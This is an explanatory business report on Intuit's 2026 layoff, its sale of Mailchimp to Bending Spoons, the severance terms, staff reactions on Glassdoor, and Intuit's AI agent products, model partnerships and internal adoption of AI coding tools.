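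He did give growth rates for Intuit's business products with and without Mailchimp. In the table, "online business" means QuickBooks Online and the services sold over the internet. "Online services" means the part of that business that includes payments, payroll, loans and Mailchimp.

| Revenue growth, February to April 2026 | With Mailchimp | Without Mailchimp |
|---|---|---|
| All business products | 15% | 17% |
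| Online business | 19% | 22% |
| Online services | 15% | 22% |

These rates make it possible to estimate how large Mailchimp was. If its revenue fell by 1% while the rest of the online business grew by 22%, Mailchimp must have brought in about 13% of online revenue a year earlier:

0.87 × 22% + 0.13 × (−1%) ≈ 19%

The same method puts Mailchimp at about 30% of online services. Both shares are approximate because Intuit rounds its growth rates.

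Intuit had been reporting growth separately without Mailchimp since well before the layoff. In its results for the first quarter of fiscal 2026, Intuit (2025) forecast that revenue from business products would grow by 14–15% over the year, or by 15.5–16.5% without Mailchimp. Intuit's other online products grew by 22%, so selling the slower-growing Mailchimp would make the online business appear to grow faster without bringing in any more revenue.

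### "Rightsizing" in May

Aujla said that as part of the layoff Intuit was "rightsizing our investment in Mailchimp", a business euphemism for shrinking it. Goodarzi, who put Mailchimp last among the four main causes of the layoff, said Intuit was resizing it "in context of the growth opportunities ahead". In other words, Intuit no longer expected Mailchimp to grow enough to justify its spending there, including on staff.

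This reason differed from those Goodarzi gave for cutting managers and coordinators. A Mailchimp engineer on a small team with no surplus managers could still have lost their job because Intuit had decided to spend less on the product.

Neither executive told Zelnick how many jobs Mailchimp lost. A count of the Atlanta cuts would not give that number, because some employees there work on other Intuit products. WARN notices may not show the Atlanta cuts, because the federal thresholds exempt many layoffs at offices that stay open.

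### Aujla's case for keeping it

Aujla then brought up a possible sale himself. He said that with the cuts, Mailchimp's cash flow would "generate more value for Intuit than a third party is likely to pay", but he limited the claim to "the current equity and debt environment for software".

A product that has stopped growing can still earn a company a good deal if most customers keep paying and it costs little to run. Cutting Mailchimp's staff would let Intuit keep more of each dollar Mailchimp brought in. Buyers usually borrow or sell shares to fund a purchase, so they will offer less if lenders are wary of software companies and investors put a low value on them. Aujla thought that in May 2026 the cash from a leaner Mailchimp was worth more than what buyers would offer.

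Whether he was right depends on how much cash Mailchimp produced and how long it would keep producing it. Suppose Intuit wanted a 10% annual return and expected the same cash from Mailchimp every year indefinitely. Mailchimp would then be worth its yearly cash flow divided by 0.10. To be worth more than the $3.68 billion Intuit later accepted, it would have to produce more than about $370 million a year after tax, or 29% of its revenue of roughly $1.26 billion. If customers kept leaving and the cash shrank by 5% a year, the divisor would rise to 0.15, and Mailchimp would have to produce about $550 million in the first year, or 44% of revenue.

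A profitable software business with few staff could plausibly reach the first figure but would have difficulty reaching the second. The case for keeping Mailchimp therefore depended heavily on stopping the loss of customers, which Intuit had not yet managed to do. Aujla did not give the analysts a cash-flow figure or the price he thought a buyer would pay.

### From a separate segment to a sale

*Intuit sells Mailchimp to Bending Spoons* (Dina, 2026) noted that Intuit began reporting Mailchimp as a separate business segment in August 2026. Slashdot's *Intuit Sells Mailchimp At About a Third of Its 2021 Purchase Price* (2026) quoted a CNBC report that Intuit had also started running it as a distinct unit. Separate reporting and separate management usually go together, because American accounting rules base a company's segments on how its top executives review the business.

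The August change removed a flat business from QuickBooks' results and gave potential buyers regular public reports on Mailchimp's performance. Companies often separate a unit before selling it, but they also do so to make their other results easier to read, so the change does not prove that Intuit had already decided to sell.

Mailchimp's revenue for the quarter ending on 31 October was $313 million, 1% less than a year earlier. EconoTimes reported that the number of paying customers had fallen and that higher prices made up for only part of the loss. For fiscal 2027, Intuit expected Mailchimp's revenue to be between $1.256 billion and $1.266 billion, flat to down 1%.

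Intuit published those figures on 19 November 2026, the day it agreed to sell Mailchimp to Bending Spoons, a Milan company that buys digital businesses and reworks them to earn more. Bending Spoons already owned AOL, Evernote, Vimeo and WeTransfer, but Mailchimp was a large purchase even for it. It agreed to buy Airtable, which makes software for building business apps, at an enterprise value of $1.285 billion, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). For Miro, an online workspace for teams, the figure was $1.355 billion, according to another law firm, Goodwin (2026). The Mailchimp price was about $1 billion more than those two combined.

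### The terms

Bending Spoons (2026) described the $3.68 billion price as Mailchimp's enterprise value, which is the value of a business before counting its cash and debts. Intuit described it in a filing as an all-cash "base purchase price" subject to customary adjustments, EconoTimes reported. The two descriptions are compatible because buyers and sellers commonly agree on a value for the business itself, then adjust the payment for its cash, debts and unpaid bills on the day it changes hands. The final payment could therefore be somewhat more or less than $3.68 billion.

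Intuit will put $368 million of the proceeds, a tenth of the price, into 8,818,595 new Bending Spoons shares, at about $41.73 each. That leaves it with about $3.31 billion in cash before any adjustments. 24/7 Wall St. and Slashdot both described the price as "cash and stock". Intuit will end up with both, but formally Bending Spoons pays in cash and Intuit then buys the shares. Some of Miro's owners likewise agreed to invest $295 million of their proceeds in Bending Spoons. These reinvestments reduce the cash Bending Spoons needs for each purchase, while the sellers take on some of the risk that its shares will fall.

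Bending Spoons is buying all of The Rocket Science Group, the company behind Mailchimp, along with other assets and liabilities of the business. The sale still needs regulatory approval, and the companies expect to complete it in early 2027. Intuit plans to use the cash to buy back its own shares before its fiscal year ends in July.

Intuit sold Mailchimp for about 31% of what it paid in 2021, a difference of more than $8 billion. The cash part of the 2021 payment alone was $2 billion more than the sale price. The $8 billion gap is not an exact measure of Intuit's loss, because Intuit also received Mailchimp's revenue and bore its costs for five years.

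### Intuit's reasons for selling

A spokesperson told Sicurella that the sale "sharpens our focus" on helping customers run and grow their businesses. According to Dina, Intuit said it would concentrate on AI tools that help businesses win customers and manage potential sales. Mailchimp also helps businesses win customers, so Intuit is keeping the aim that led it to buy the company, but it now intends to pursue that aim with newer products of its own. Intuit has set aside the cash from the sale for buybacks, so the money will not directly fund those products.

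The sale went against Aujla's conclusion in May that Mailchimp was worth more kept than sold. A company would not normally sell a business for less than it expected the business to be worth if kept, so by November either the $3.68 billion price was higher than Aujla had expected or Intuit had lowered its own estimate of Mailchimp's value. A wish for more focus does not explain the change by itself, because Intuit was already seeking focus in May.

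Both explanations have some support. Bending Spoons had recently listed its shares on Nasdaq, which gave it another way to raise money, and its purchases of Airtable and Miro showed it was willing to spend. The May cuts may also have helped, because a Mailchimp that cost less to run would produce more cash for a buyer too. On the other side, Intuit had gone another two quarters without getting Mailchimp to grow. Mailchimp's revenue was falling about as slowly as in the spring, but it was depending on higher prices to make up for lost customers, and a company can raise prices only so far before more customers leave.

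Aujla also had a reason to sound reluctant, since seeming eager to sell tends to attract lower offers. He spoke of what a buyer was "likely to pay" and did not mention a bid. Outsiders don't know whether anyone made an offer in May or how much cash Intuit expected from Mailchimp, so they cannot tell whether his estimate was wrong at the time or only out of date by November. Nor can they conclude from the sale that Intuit cut Mailchimp's staff in order to sell it.

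### What the sale means for Mailchimp's staff

Bending Spoons chief executive Luca Ferrari promised to "invest substantially" in Mailchimp after the sale. When Bending Spoons completed its purchase of Airtable, it also promised to invest heavily in that company's product, customer support and sales. Neither promise rules out job cuts, since a company can spend more on a product while employing fewer people to make it.

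EconoTimes reported that Bending Spoons might reorganise Mailchimp's teams. The report appears to be based on a general passage in the announcement about the changes Bending Spoons makes to businesses it buys. These changes are "typically deep" and include reorganising teams, replacing technology and finding ways to earn more from customers, often with AI. Bending Spoons did not set out a plan for Mailchimp's employees, but those who kept their jobs in May have good reason to expect another reorganisation in 2027.

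Intuit told Sicurella that it remained "committed" to its Atlanta office, a "key hub" for recruiting and keeping staff. That assurance covers the office and the people who will still work for Intuit. Mailchimp is headquartered in the same office, and Sicurella wrote that it was unclear how the sale would affect Mailchimp's Atlanta workforce.

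## What departing employees received and how staff reacted

Intuit offered all its departing American employees the same severance formula, whether they had worked on Mailchimp, coordinated projects or managed other managers. The terms were good compared with those of other large technology layoffs in 2026. Most employees who criticised Intuit online afterwards complained about its leaders, morale or job security, and several of them praised the pay and benefits.

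### The terms

In his memo of 20 May, Goodarzi promised departing employees in the United States:

- 16 weeks of base pay, plus two weeks for each year at Intuit;
- a paid transition period until 31 July, their last day;
- the company shares due to them in July, and eligibility for a bonus;
- at least six months of "health insurance support" if they belonged to an Intuit medical plan, and free mental health support for up to 60 days after they left;
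- help with CVs, interviews and job searches, and free advice from outside immigration experts.

Employees in other countries would get a package based on local requirements. Intuit did not publish the amounts.

The last day mattered because Intuit pays staff partly in restricted stock units, which turn into shares on set dates if the employee still works there. Someone who left on 20 May would normally have lost the July shares. Intuit's share price had fallen by more than 40% in 2026, according to HRD America, so those shares were worth less than before. In the Glassdoor review *Once a great place, now toxic with bad management* (2026), an anonymous developer had already complained on 5 May that the value of the awards had "dropped drastically".

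Intuit had used the same severance formula in 2024, when Fortune reported that it was the most generous package the company had ever offered. American employees had 61 days between the announcement and their last day in 2024, and 72 days in 2026.

### What the terms were worth

Suppose an employee had worked at Intuit for six years and earned $156,000 a year, or $3,000 a week. The severance would be:

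16 + (2 × 6) = 28 weeks, or $84,000

Before that, the employee would receive a little over ten weeks' pay, about $31,000, during the transition period. Together, the two payments would replace normal pay until mid-February 2027. A colleague who had just joined would be covered until about 20 November 2026.

Intuit was legally required to give many of its American employees most of the transition period, because the WARN Act requires 60 days' notice of a large layoff. Federal law does not require severance pay, so the 28 weeks of severance were a better sign of the company's generosity.

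The charge estimated in Intuit's *Form 8-K* (2026) works out to about $97,000 to $110,000 per departing employee. By 31 July, Intuit had recorded a charge of $293 million, or about $95,000 per person, though it had allowed until the end of October to finish the layoff.

Individual packages could differ widely from these averages. Under the American formula, a new employee earning $2,000 a week would get $32,000, and a manager with 20 years' service earning $5,000 a week would get $280,000. The charge also covers benefits and packages in other countries, and the number of people is an estimate.

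The 2024 layoff cost $238 million for about 1,800 people, or $132,000 each. That is well above the 2026 average, even though the severance formula for U.S. employees was the same. The people who left in 2024 may have been better paid or had longer service, or more of them may have worked in the United States. Intuit has not published the figures that would explain the difference.

### Comparison with other companies

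A table in HRD America compares Intuit's severance terms with those of Meta, the owner of Facebook, which began notifying 8,000 employees of their dismissal on the same day, and Atlassian, an Australian maker of workplace software.

| Company | Base severance | Extra per year of service | Total after six years | Health cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intuit | 16 weeks | 2 weeks | 28 weeks | At least 6 months |
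| Meta | 16 weeks | 2 weeks | 28 weeks | 18 months |
| Atlassian | At least 16 weeks | 1 week | At least 22 weeks | 6 months |

Intuit matched Meta on pay but promised a third as much health coverage. That is a large difference in the United States, where most working-age people get health insurance through an employer. Goodarzi did not say whether "support" meant Intuit would pay the full cost of the insurance.

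Two later packages were more generous in some respects. In July, Microsoft offered up to 39 weeks of base pay, according to *Microsoft's severance package hits up to 39 weeks of base pay* (Tilo, 2026). Goodarzi mentioned no upper limit on Intuit's severance, so an employee with 12 years' service would get 40 weeks, one more than Microsoft's maximum. In November, the design software company Canva offered a year of healthcare and $10,000 project grants, according to *A master-class in how to handle layoffs* (Lin, 2026).

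The trade publication MediaPost credited Intuit with taking "better care of the people it is laying off than certain tech giants do". Its article *Intuit Pink Slips* praised the severance and the long notice, though the law required most of that notice.

### Workers on visas

The transition period was especially valuable to foreign employees whose right to live in the United States depended on their jobs. Many foreign engineers in the US technology industry hold H-1B visas, which an employer has to sponsor. If they lose their job, they generally have up to 60 days, or until their permission to stay runs out if that is sooner, to find another sponsor, change to a different visa or leave the country.

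The 60 days normally start after the last day of paid employment. Intuit kept these workers on the payroll until 31 July, so they had until 29 September. If it had instead ended their jobs on 20 May and added ten weeks' pay to their severance, they would have received the same money, but their 60 days would have ended on 19 July.

Severance pay does not extend the deadline. An H-1B worker with six years' service could therefore have had to leave the country with more than four months of severance left. Intuit did not disclose how many of the departing employees held visas.

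### Leaving and looking for work

Goodarzi's assurance that the cuts did not reflect on individuals could help departing employees when they applied for jobs, because employers would have less reason to suspect that Intuit had dismissed them for poor work. After the 2024 layoff, which Intuit had partly linked to performance, an anonymous manager wrote in Glassdoor's *Layoff announcement* (2024) that there was "more shaming" of those who left.

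The assurance is easiest to believe where Intuit closed an office or eliminated a whole team. If it cut only some of the product managers in a group, someone had to choose which ones, and past performance may have influenced the choice. Goodarzi did not say how Intuit chose.

The Miami Herald reported that the jobs in a Credit Karma legal notice included senior roles such as chief privacy officer, deputy general counsel and director of engineering, as well as editors, designers and software engineers. Credit Karma wrote that it did not plan to coordinate help for these employees with the local workforce board, a public body that supports people who lose their jobs, and referred them to the state's job centres. Intuit was also offering them its own job-search service.

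There is little public evidence of where the departing employees went. They were looking for work at a bad time, since HRD America cited a count of more than 128,000 technology jobs cut worldwide between January and 20 May 2026.

Departing employees do not appear to have sued Intuit over the layoff. One reason may be that American employers often require people to give up the right to sue in return for severance, although Goodarzi did not mention such a condition in the memo.

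### What employees wrote

Few if any employees have discussed the layoff publicly under their own names. Most accounts are anonymous reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers. Readers cannot check who wrote a review, and people with strong feelings are more likely to post one, so the reviews may not represent the views of Intuit's staff as a whole.

On the day of the layoff, one Glassdoor reviewer accused Intuit's leaders of "speaking like they care when they don't really care about anyone". Another also called the company toxic, but blamed poor managers and "legacy entitled employees" and thought Intuit needed "real weeding". Glassdoor's *Intuit reviews* gave the company an overall rating of 4.2 out of 5, and 79% of reviewers approved of Goodarzi. Most of the 11,742 reviews behind those figures were probably written before the layoff, so the scores are a poor guide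 to how staff felt after it.

Some engineers objected to Intuit's emphasis on AI. Two days after the announcement, one wrote in Glassdoor's *Good people remain, but the company has lost its way* (2026) that the company had "sold its soul in the name of AI Acceleration". Another, who gave Intuit four stars out of five in Glassdoor's *Great benefits and culture, but concerns over layoffs* (2026), liked having access to AI tools but thought the company paid too much attention to measures of AI use. Neither claimed that AI had replaced the people who left.

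Goodarzi had promised a faster company, but a product manager wrote on 15 June that Intuit was "in paralysis" (Glassdoor, *Company in paralysis and morale in the toilet*, 2026). Two days later, a reviewer who seemed to work in finance described last-minute changes and overlapping projects "with no one knowing who is leading" (Glassdoor, *Worsening culture and ineffective leadership*, 2026). Coordinators are there to prevent this sort of confusion, but it is also the complexity that Goodarzi said he wanted to remove. The reviews came less than a month after the announcement, too early to tell whether he or the reviewers were right.

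The product manager also claimed that Intuit removed 8% of its staff every year through "performance management". An engineer had made a similar complaint on Glassdoor a year earlier, in *Mandatory 8% layoff without any reason* (2025). At Intuit's size, 8% would be about 1,450 people a year, in addition to the large layoffs. Neither reviewer gave evidence for the figure.

### Those who stayed

About 15,100 employees kept their jobs. Goodarzi wrote to them, acknowledging "a difficult day" and asking them to support one another and go to their managers if they needed anything. He did not tell them who would take over the departing employees' work or whether more cuts might follow. HRD America, which mistakenly wrote that his memo did not address the people staying, warned of "survivor syndrome", the guilt, anxiety and lower productivity that can follow when colleagues lose their jobs.

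An engineer wrote on 5 July that teams had to keep performing after losing some of their best people, and claimed in Glassdoor's *Decent benefits overshadowed by low morale and instability* (2026) that most employees were "hoping to be part of that next layoff and get severance". One person cannot know what most of a company's staff hope for, but employees did have a financial reason to prefer being laid off to resigning. Under the May terms, an employee with six years' service would get 28 weeks' pay if laid off, but would normally get no severance after resigning. The reviewer who seemed to work in finance thought that many colleagues would already have left if the job market were better.

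Another reviewer gave Intuit five stars on the same day in July, praising its flexibility and benefits. Some of the unhappiness predated the layoff. In April, an employee complained that Intuit had stopped surveying its staff, which closed off a way to give honest feedback. If that is true, Intuit's leaders also lost a good way to learn how the layoff affected morale.

### Goodarzi's pay

Some press coverage contrasted the layoff with the pay of Goodarzi, the chief executive who ordered it. Iyer (2026) reported in TechCrunch's *Intuit to lay off over 3,000 employees to refocus on AI* that Goodarzi had received $36.8 million in fiscal 2025, including cash incentives and share awards. Intuit did not respond when Iyer asked whether Goodarzi, other managers or the directors would take a pay cut. HRD America also reported the pay figure and the lack of a response.

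The silence is weak evidence that Intuit had ruled out a pay cut, because Iyer's article appeared at 8:14 a.m. in California, almost five hours before the company published the memo. The reported pay was for a year that had ended almost ten months before the layoff. Quiver Quantitative reported that it had risen by less than 1% from the year before, and Intuit reported that shareholders approved the executives' pay in an advisory vote in January 2026. Companies generally value share awards on the day they grant them, so the later fall in Intuit's share price probably made Goodarzi's awards worth less than the reported figure.

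A pay cut for Goodarzi would have saved few jobs. If each employee cost Intuit $250,000 a year, his entire $36.8 million pay would have covered about 147 of them, fewer than 5% of those laid off. The criticism is more convincing as a complaint about fairness, because thousands of employees lost their jobs over a structure that he and his executives had built, while he announced no sacrifice of his own.

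## Intuit's AI products and its own use of AI

Goodarzi told employees that the layoff would put more resources into three Big Bets. The first is to have Intuit's AI platform do more of the customer's work. QuickBooks customers already use AI agents to sort payments and keep their books up to date, and in May 2026 Intuit announced that it would charge for AI by usage on top of subscriptions. Intuit's engineers had switched to working with AI coding agents a few months earlier, although some of the best engineers objected.

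### From a chatbot to agents

In 2023 Intuit launched Intuit Assist, an AI assistant that customers used mainly through a chat window beside Intuit's products. It "flopped", particularly in QuickBooks, according to VentureBeat's *How Intuit killed the chatbot crutch and built an agentic AI playbook*. Alex Balazs, Intuit's chief technology officer, told VentureBeat that putting human-like chat beside a well-designed screen "doesn't necessarily make it better".

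In July 2025 Intuit added agents to QuickBooks and changed its subscription prices. Intuit now sells its AI for businesses under the name Intuit Intelligence. In August 2026 Intuit told analysts that the system keeps a customer's books current, flags unusual entries, forecasts cash flow and starts tasks for the customer.

Human experts are still part of Intuit's plan, partly because of how much customers spend on them. Goodarzi said in May that customers "buy confidence, not code" and spend at least seven times as much on accounting and tax experts as on software. Under the approach he calls "services as software", Intuit sells the finished work, uses AI to do most of it cheaply, and has a person take responsibility for the result, as in TurboTax Live.

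### One payment through the accounting agent

Suppose a café owner spends $180 at a supermarket with the business's bank card. QuickBooks imports the payment's date, amount and shop name from the bank. Someone then has to categorize the payment, because the café's profit and tax return depend on which payments count as business costs.

The accounting agent suggests a category for a payment. According to Intuit's help page, Intuit Intelligence learns how a company works from its accounting and payments data, so the owner does not have to upload files or explain the business. If the owner put earlier payments to a supermarket under "ingredients", the agent will probably suggest "ingredients" for the next one.

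The owner can then accept the suggestion or change it. The bank's record looks the same whether she bought milk for the café or dinner for her family. If she bought dinner, the $180 is not a business cost. Accepting the suggestion would then make the café's profit look $180 too low, and she might claim a tax deduction she is not entitled to.

Later checks could easily miss the mistake. *Mid-market ERP* (Faye, 2026) reported that Intuit is also automating reconciliation, in which a business compares its books with its bank statement. The two would still match, because $180 did leave the café's account. An agent looking for unusual entries would have no reason to flag an ordinary sum at a familiar shop.

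Other decisions need someone who knows the accounting rules, such as whether the café should count the full cost of a new oven this year or spread it over several. The owner can ask her own accountant or pay for one of Intuit's experts, who Intuit says "pick up where the automation leaves off".

Intuit has been less clear about how much its customers will have to approve. In May, Goodarzi promised agents that would "complete critical workflows autonomously". In August he described a future in which customers are "simply approving financial decisions". *Intuit Connect 2026* (isaacobannon, 2026) reports that the main message of Intuit's October conference for accountants and businesses was to leave final decisions to the professional. These descriptions are compatible if the agents finish low-risk steps alone and stop before important ones, but Intuit then has to decide which steps are important.

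Approval also protects a business only if someone checks the suggestion first. An owner who has accepted several hundred correct suggestions has little reason to study the next one, and could easily approve the supermarket payment without checking it.

### What the usage figures measure

Intuit said in May that the accounting agent was making recommendations on more than 50 million transactions a week. That is an average of about five a week for each of Intuit's roughly 10 million business customers, although many of them probably do not use the agent.

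The figure includes every suggestion the agent made, whether the customer accepted or corrected it. If the agent were wrong 2% of the time, it would make a million wrong suggestions a week. The total also doesn't show how much work the agent has saved, because QuickBooks already suggested categories for bank transactions before it had agents.

Intuit's user figures have similar gaps. More than 2 million business customers had used the agents by December 2025, with "repeat engagement of over 80%", according to Fortune's *How Intuit's chief AI officer supercharged the company's emerging technologies teams* (2025). A customer who tried an agent twice in five months might count as a repeat user.

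Intuit had a better measure by August 2026, when more than 75% of Intuit Enterprise Suite customers were using its agents every month, which suggests they found the agents useful enough to keep. But the suite's revenue was running at about $145 million a year, less than 1% of Intuit's total, and its customers are larger businesses with more routine bookkeeping to hand over than a typical QuickBooks customer has.

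Intuit also claimed in August that millions of customers were getting paid four days faster and doing 30% less manual work, but it did not say what it had compared them with. If it compared firms that used the AI with firms that did not, some of the difference may come from other ways in which early adopters differ from the rest. Accountants using Intuit's Accountant Suite estimated that they spent nearly 30% more of their time advising clients, which would mean, for instance, 13 hours a week instead of 10.

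Goodarzi said in May that the business tax agent had found "millions of dollars in deductions". A deduction lowers taxable income, so the tax saved is much less than the deduction. A company paying the 21% federal corporate rate saves $210,000 from $1 million of deductions, if the tax authorities accept them.

Neither the May nor the August remarks include an error rate. A tester could measure one by hiding the categories in books that accountants had already sorted and counting how often the agent chose the same ones. The tester would also need to separate harmless mistakes, such as filing printer paper under "postage", from those that change a firm's tax.

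### The agreement with OpenAI

Intuit relies partly on other companies' AI models. On 18 November 2025 it announced a multi-year agreement with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI's models would help run some of Intuit's agents, including those for cash-flow forecasts, tax preparation and payroll, according to OpenAI (2025). Intuit's employees would also continue to use ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies.

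Reports differ on how much Intuit agreed to pay OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *Intuit to Spend Over $100 Million on OpenAI Models in New Deal* (2025) reported more than $100 million over a multi-year contract. Bramwell, in *Intuit Reaches Multiyear Deal with OpenAI to Bring Its Roster of Apps*, wrote that Intuit would pay that much "annually". Bloomberg's version is more likely to be right, because OpenAI itself referred to a "$100M+ agreement" and Fortune also valued the multi-year contract at $100 million. If the contract lasted three years, that would be about $33 million a year. Even $100 million a year would be less than half a percent of Intuit's fiscal 2026 revenue.

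The agreement also put Intuit's products inside ChatGPT. Users can look for credit cards and loans that suit their finances, ask tax questions, estimate a refund or arrange to speak to a tax expert. Businesses can get advice on cash flow and send marketing emails.

Bramwell gave the example of a couple who tell ChatGPT that they have just married, bought a house and earned about $175,000, and ask what their refund will be. A refund is the tax a household has already paid minus the tax it owes. The couple have not said how much tax their employers withheld, so no software can calculate the refund from that question alone. TurboTax has to ask for more information or make assumptions, and its answer is only as accurate as the information the couple then provide.

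Constellation Research's *Intuit, OpenAI forge integration pact* predicted that both companies would benefit. Intuit could reach ChatGPT's 800 million users, and OpenAI could show its new app features to Intuit's 100 million customers. Many people are probably in both groups, so each company gained fewer new prospects than those totals. Intuit also pays OpenAI and gives people a reason to bring their financial questions to ChatGPT.

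### The agreement with Anthropic

On 24 February 2026 Intuit announced a second multi-year agreement, this one with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Intuit (2026) did not disclose a sum. Under the agreement, Intuit's customers would build their own agents with Anthropic's tools, Claude users would get access to Intuit's products, and Intuit's engineers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

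The custom agents are for mid-market businesses. Intuit's example was a restaurant group with 15 locations, whose managers could describe the agent they wanted in ordinary language. The agent would combine sales and stock records from other software with the food costs, payroll and working hours in Intuit Enterprise Suite, and could then identify which restaurants were earning less than the others. An analyst could do the same with a spreadsheet, but would have to collect the data from each system every time.

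Intuit's products later became available in Claude. Intuit said that TurboTax's refund estimates in Claude use the same core framework as TurboTax itself. This is safer than having a language model calculate the tax, because tax software applies fixed rules and gives the same answer for the same inputs. The model still has to interpret the user's text and pass on the right figures. Credit Karma members can ask how paying off a card might affect their credit score, and QuickBooks customers can compare their business with similar ones in their industry and region. Mailchimp is also available in Claude, though Intuit has since agreed to sell it.

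The agreement gives Anthropic a large corporate customer and lets Claude users do financial tasks that a general chatbot does poorly. Intuit gets a second supplier of advanced models, which should make it less dependent on OpenAI. It also gets another place to find customers. On 19 November 2026, Goodarzi called AI tools "new front doors for discovery", according to PYMNTS's *Intuit CEO Says AI Tools Are New Front Doors for Discovery* (2026).

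Intuit takes a risk by reaching customers through chatbots, because a person who gets a good enough answer from one may never open TurboTax. Some investors fear that AI will replace Intuit's software altogether. Goodarzi told analysts in May that people might first encounter Intuit through an OpenAI or Anthropic model, but that "you can't run your business with an LLM" (large language model), Constellation Research reported. He argued that managing books, money and payroll requires accuracy and legal compliance, and that businesses want human experts available in case the AI makes a mistake.

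That argument is stronger for payroll than for a simple tax question. An employer that miscalculates payroll can owe its staff and the government money within weeks, so it has good reason to pay for a specialised system. Someone who wants to know whether a donation is deductible risks less, and a general chatbot may be enough.

### The August 2026 lineup

On the day of the layoff, Goodarzi promised that a "sweeping expansion" of the AI products would come in August. Businesses and accountants would work from one "control tower", where agents would report what they found and act on it. Intuit would raise prices for its more expensive plans and introduce a charge based on how much customers used its AI and human experts.

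Intuit launched much of this on time. *Intuit announces Intuit Intelligence Chat, other upgrades for Enterprise Suite and QBOA* (Gaetano, 2026) reported the first mid-market products on 13 August. Intuit Intelligence Chat answers questions using a business's own data and can also take actions, according to *Intuit Introduces New Capabilities Across Enterprise Suite, QBO Advanced* (Bramwell, 2026). Intuit had returned to chat three years after Intuit Assist, this time with a product that could do some of the work.

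In the same month, Intuit added new AI features to the Accountant Suite, which accounting firms use to manage their clients' books and taxes. More than 150,000 accountants were using the suite, about 15% of the 1 million that Intuit says are on its platform. The new features were at most a few weeks old when Intuit gave that figure, so it mostly reflects adoption before they were added.

Agent Studio, Intuit's tool for building custom agents, had its first users by October. Ashley Still, who runs Intuit's mid-market business, told Faye's colleagues in an interview at Intuit's own conference that two accounting firms, Citrin Cooperman and Sorren, were already using agents they had built with it. Their use shows that the tool works outside a demonstration, but two customers are too few to show wide demand.

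Still also claimed that half of all mid-market businesses fail when they try to move to a new ERP system, the software a larger company uses to manage its finances and operations. She said an attempt typically costs $60,000 and takes six months. Intuit's alternative is for a growing business to keep its records with Intuit and upgrade to Enterprise Suite. The failure rate she cited is useful for selling that product, and she did not give a source for it.

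QuickBooks prices rose on 1 August. The table shows the new monthly prices and the number of users each plan allows, from AuditFriendly's *How much does QuickBooks Online cost after the August 2026 price increase?*

| QuickBooks Online plan | Price per month | Users included |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Start | $38 | 1 |
| Essentials | $85 | 3 |
| Plus | $140 | 5 |
| Advanced | $340 | 25 |

Fourlane's *2026 pricing increase for QBO and QBO Payroll* (2026) gives the same $85 for Essentials and offers new customers half off for three months. The Advanced price now includes payroll and bill payment, which customers on the other plans buy separately. Intuit sets Enterprise Suite's price in each customer's contract and did not change it on 1 August, according to Insightful Accountant's *Don't forget about the August 1st QuickBooks Online Price Changes*.

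The usage charge works like a phone plan with a data limit. Before the August launch, an Intuit help page listed a limit of 25 chat prompts a month for each eligible QuickBooks plan. After the 25th, the chat stopped working until the next billing period unless the customer bought more. One person asking a question each working day would use nearly all 25 prompts. Split evenly, the allowance would give five people on a Plus plan five questions each, and 25 people on an Advanced plan one each.

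The limit applies to questions people type into the chat, so it would not stop the accounting agent from suggesting categories in the background. Intuit also set monthly limits on a trial feature that automatically reminds customers about unpaid invoices.

Intuit has a sound reason to charge this way, because AI models cost money each time someone uses them, while traditional software costs very little to run for one more user. Under a flat subscription, a firm that asked 1,000 questions a month would pay the same as one that asked none. But small businesses may ask fewer questions if their use is metered, and Intuit wants them to rely on its AI more. In Intuit's early tests, the paid services were most popular with customers who had complicated businesses on the Plus and Advanced plans, who can also best afford them.

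In August, Intuit listed higher use of Intuit Intelligence among its priorities for fiscal 2027. It did not report revenue from the new charge, which would have been too recent to bring in much.

Intuit also introduced a cheaper option, QuickBooks Free. By July, more than 20,000 customers were using it or had moved from it to a paid plan, compared with 8.9 million paying online customers. For taxpayers, Intuit promised that AI would handle "the vast majority of tax situations". Customers would provide their documents, AI would enter the figures and look for credits and deductions, and an expert with access to all the details could take over. The first large test will be the filing season in early 2027.

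### AI coding tools inside Intuit

Intuit's engineers switched to what the company calls agent-driven development in late February or early March 2026, according to *How Fortune 500 software giant Intuit rebuilt jobs around AI agents* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Coding agents had improved sharply over the winter, when Anthropic released two new versions of its Claude Opus model. Balazs said that people were now helping the agents write code, whereas previously the agents had helped people.

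In September Intuit told investors that in the first 90 days, code moved 40% faster from first commit (when a change is first saved) to merge (when it joins the main version of the product). It also said each change was 31% less likely to break something. The 90 days ended in late May or early June, so most of them came before the layoff.

Both figures come from Intuit and are easy to misread. If a change used to take ten days, "40% faster" could mean it now takes six, or about seven if Intuit was measuring speed. The figure covers only the time from first commit to merge, so it leaves out the time engineers spend deciding what to build and releasing it to customers.

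The second figure is a rate, so the number of faulty changes may not have fallen. If engineers used to make 1,000 changes a month and 100 of them broke something, then at a rate 31% lower, 1,450 changes would still produce about 100 faulty ones. A lower rate is still a good sign, since engineers who rush usually make more mistakes. But comparing two periods cannot separate the agents' effect from that of other changes, such as new rules for reviewing code.

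In December 2025, before the switch, Fortune reported that generative AI had made coding 40% faster on average and that each developer was delivering 39% more code. This 40% figure measures the time spent writing code, while the earlier 40% figure measures the time a change takes to reach the main product. The amount of code is a poor measure of success, because a good engineer can sometimes solve a problem by deleting code.

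### The engineers who objected

Balazs runs a technology organisation of about 9,000 people and still writes code himself. He told Lichtenberg that some of his best software engineers had messaged him early in 2026 to say that their "entire identity" was tied to writing code, and that they would lose that identity if they started working with agents.

In IT Brew's *Prompting the people*, Balazs also recalled lifelong coders who insisted they could write better code than an agent. He replied that the question was whether the agent could write it faster, and whether the result was good enough to solve the problem. That may persuade an engineer worried about quality, but it does little to reassure one who enjoys writing code, since a faster agent leaves less of it for a person to write.

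Intuit's principal engineers have to approve code before it goes to customers, and agents were giving them much more of it to review. Chris Kasten, then Intuit's chief architect, said that the company's first AI review agent made this worse by flagging every section of every change. A large change could take hours to review. Kasten said the principal engineers were "basically rioting" because they spent their time reviewing code and no longer got to build anything.

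Intuit responded by having those engineers write their own instructions for the review agents. It then shared the best ones across the company. The agents now direct a reviewer to the few parts of a change that need a person's judgement. The engineers got back some time and some control over the tools they had complained about.

Marketers had similar worries. Intuit wanted agents to choose groups of customers for a campaign and set up tests of different versions of an advertisement. Balazs described the marketers' reaction as "This is my job. So what do I do?" He said much of the effort went into convincing people that they still had jobs, and Intuit had to redefine those jobs.

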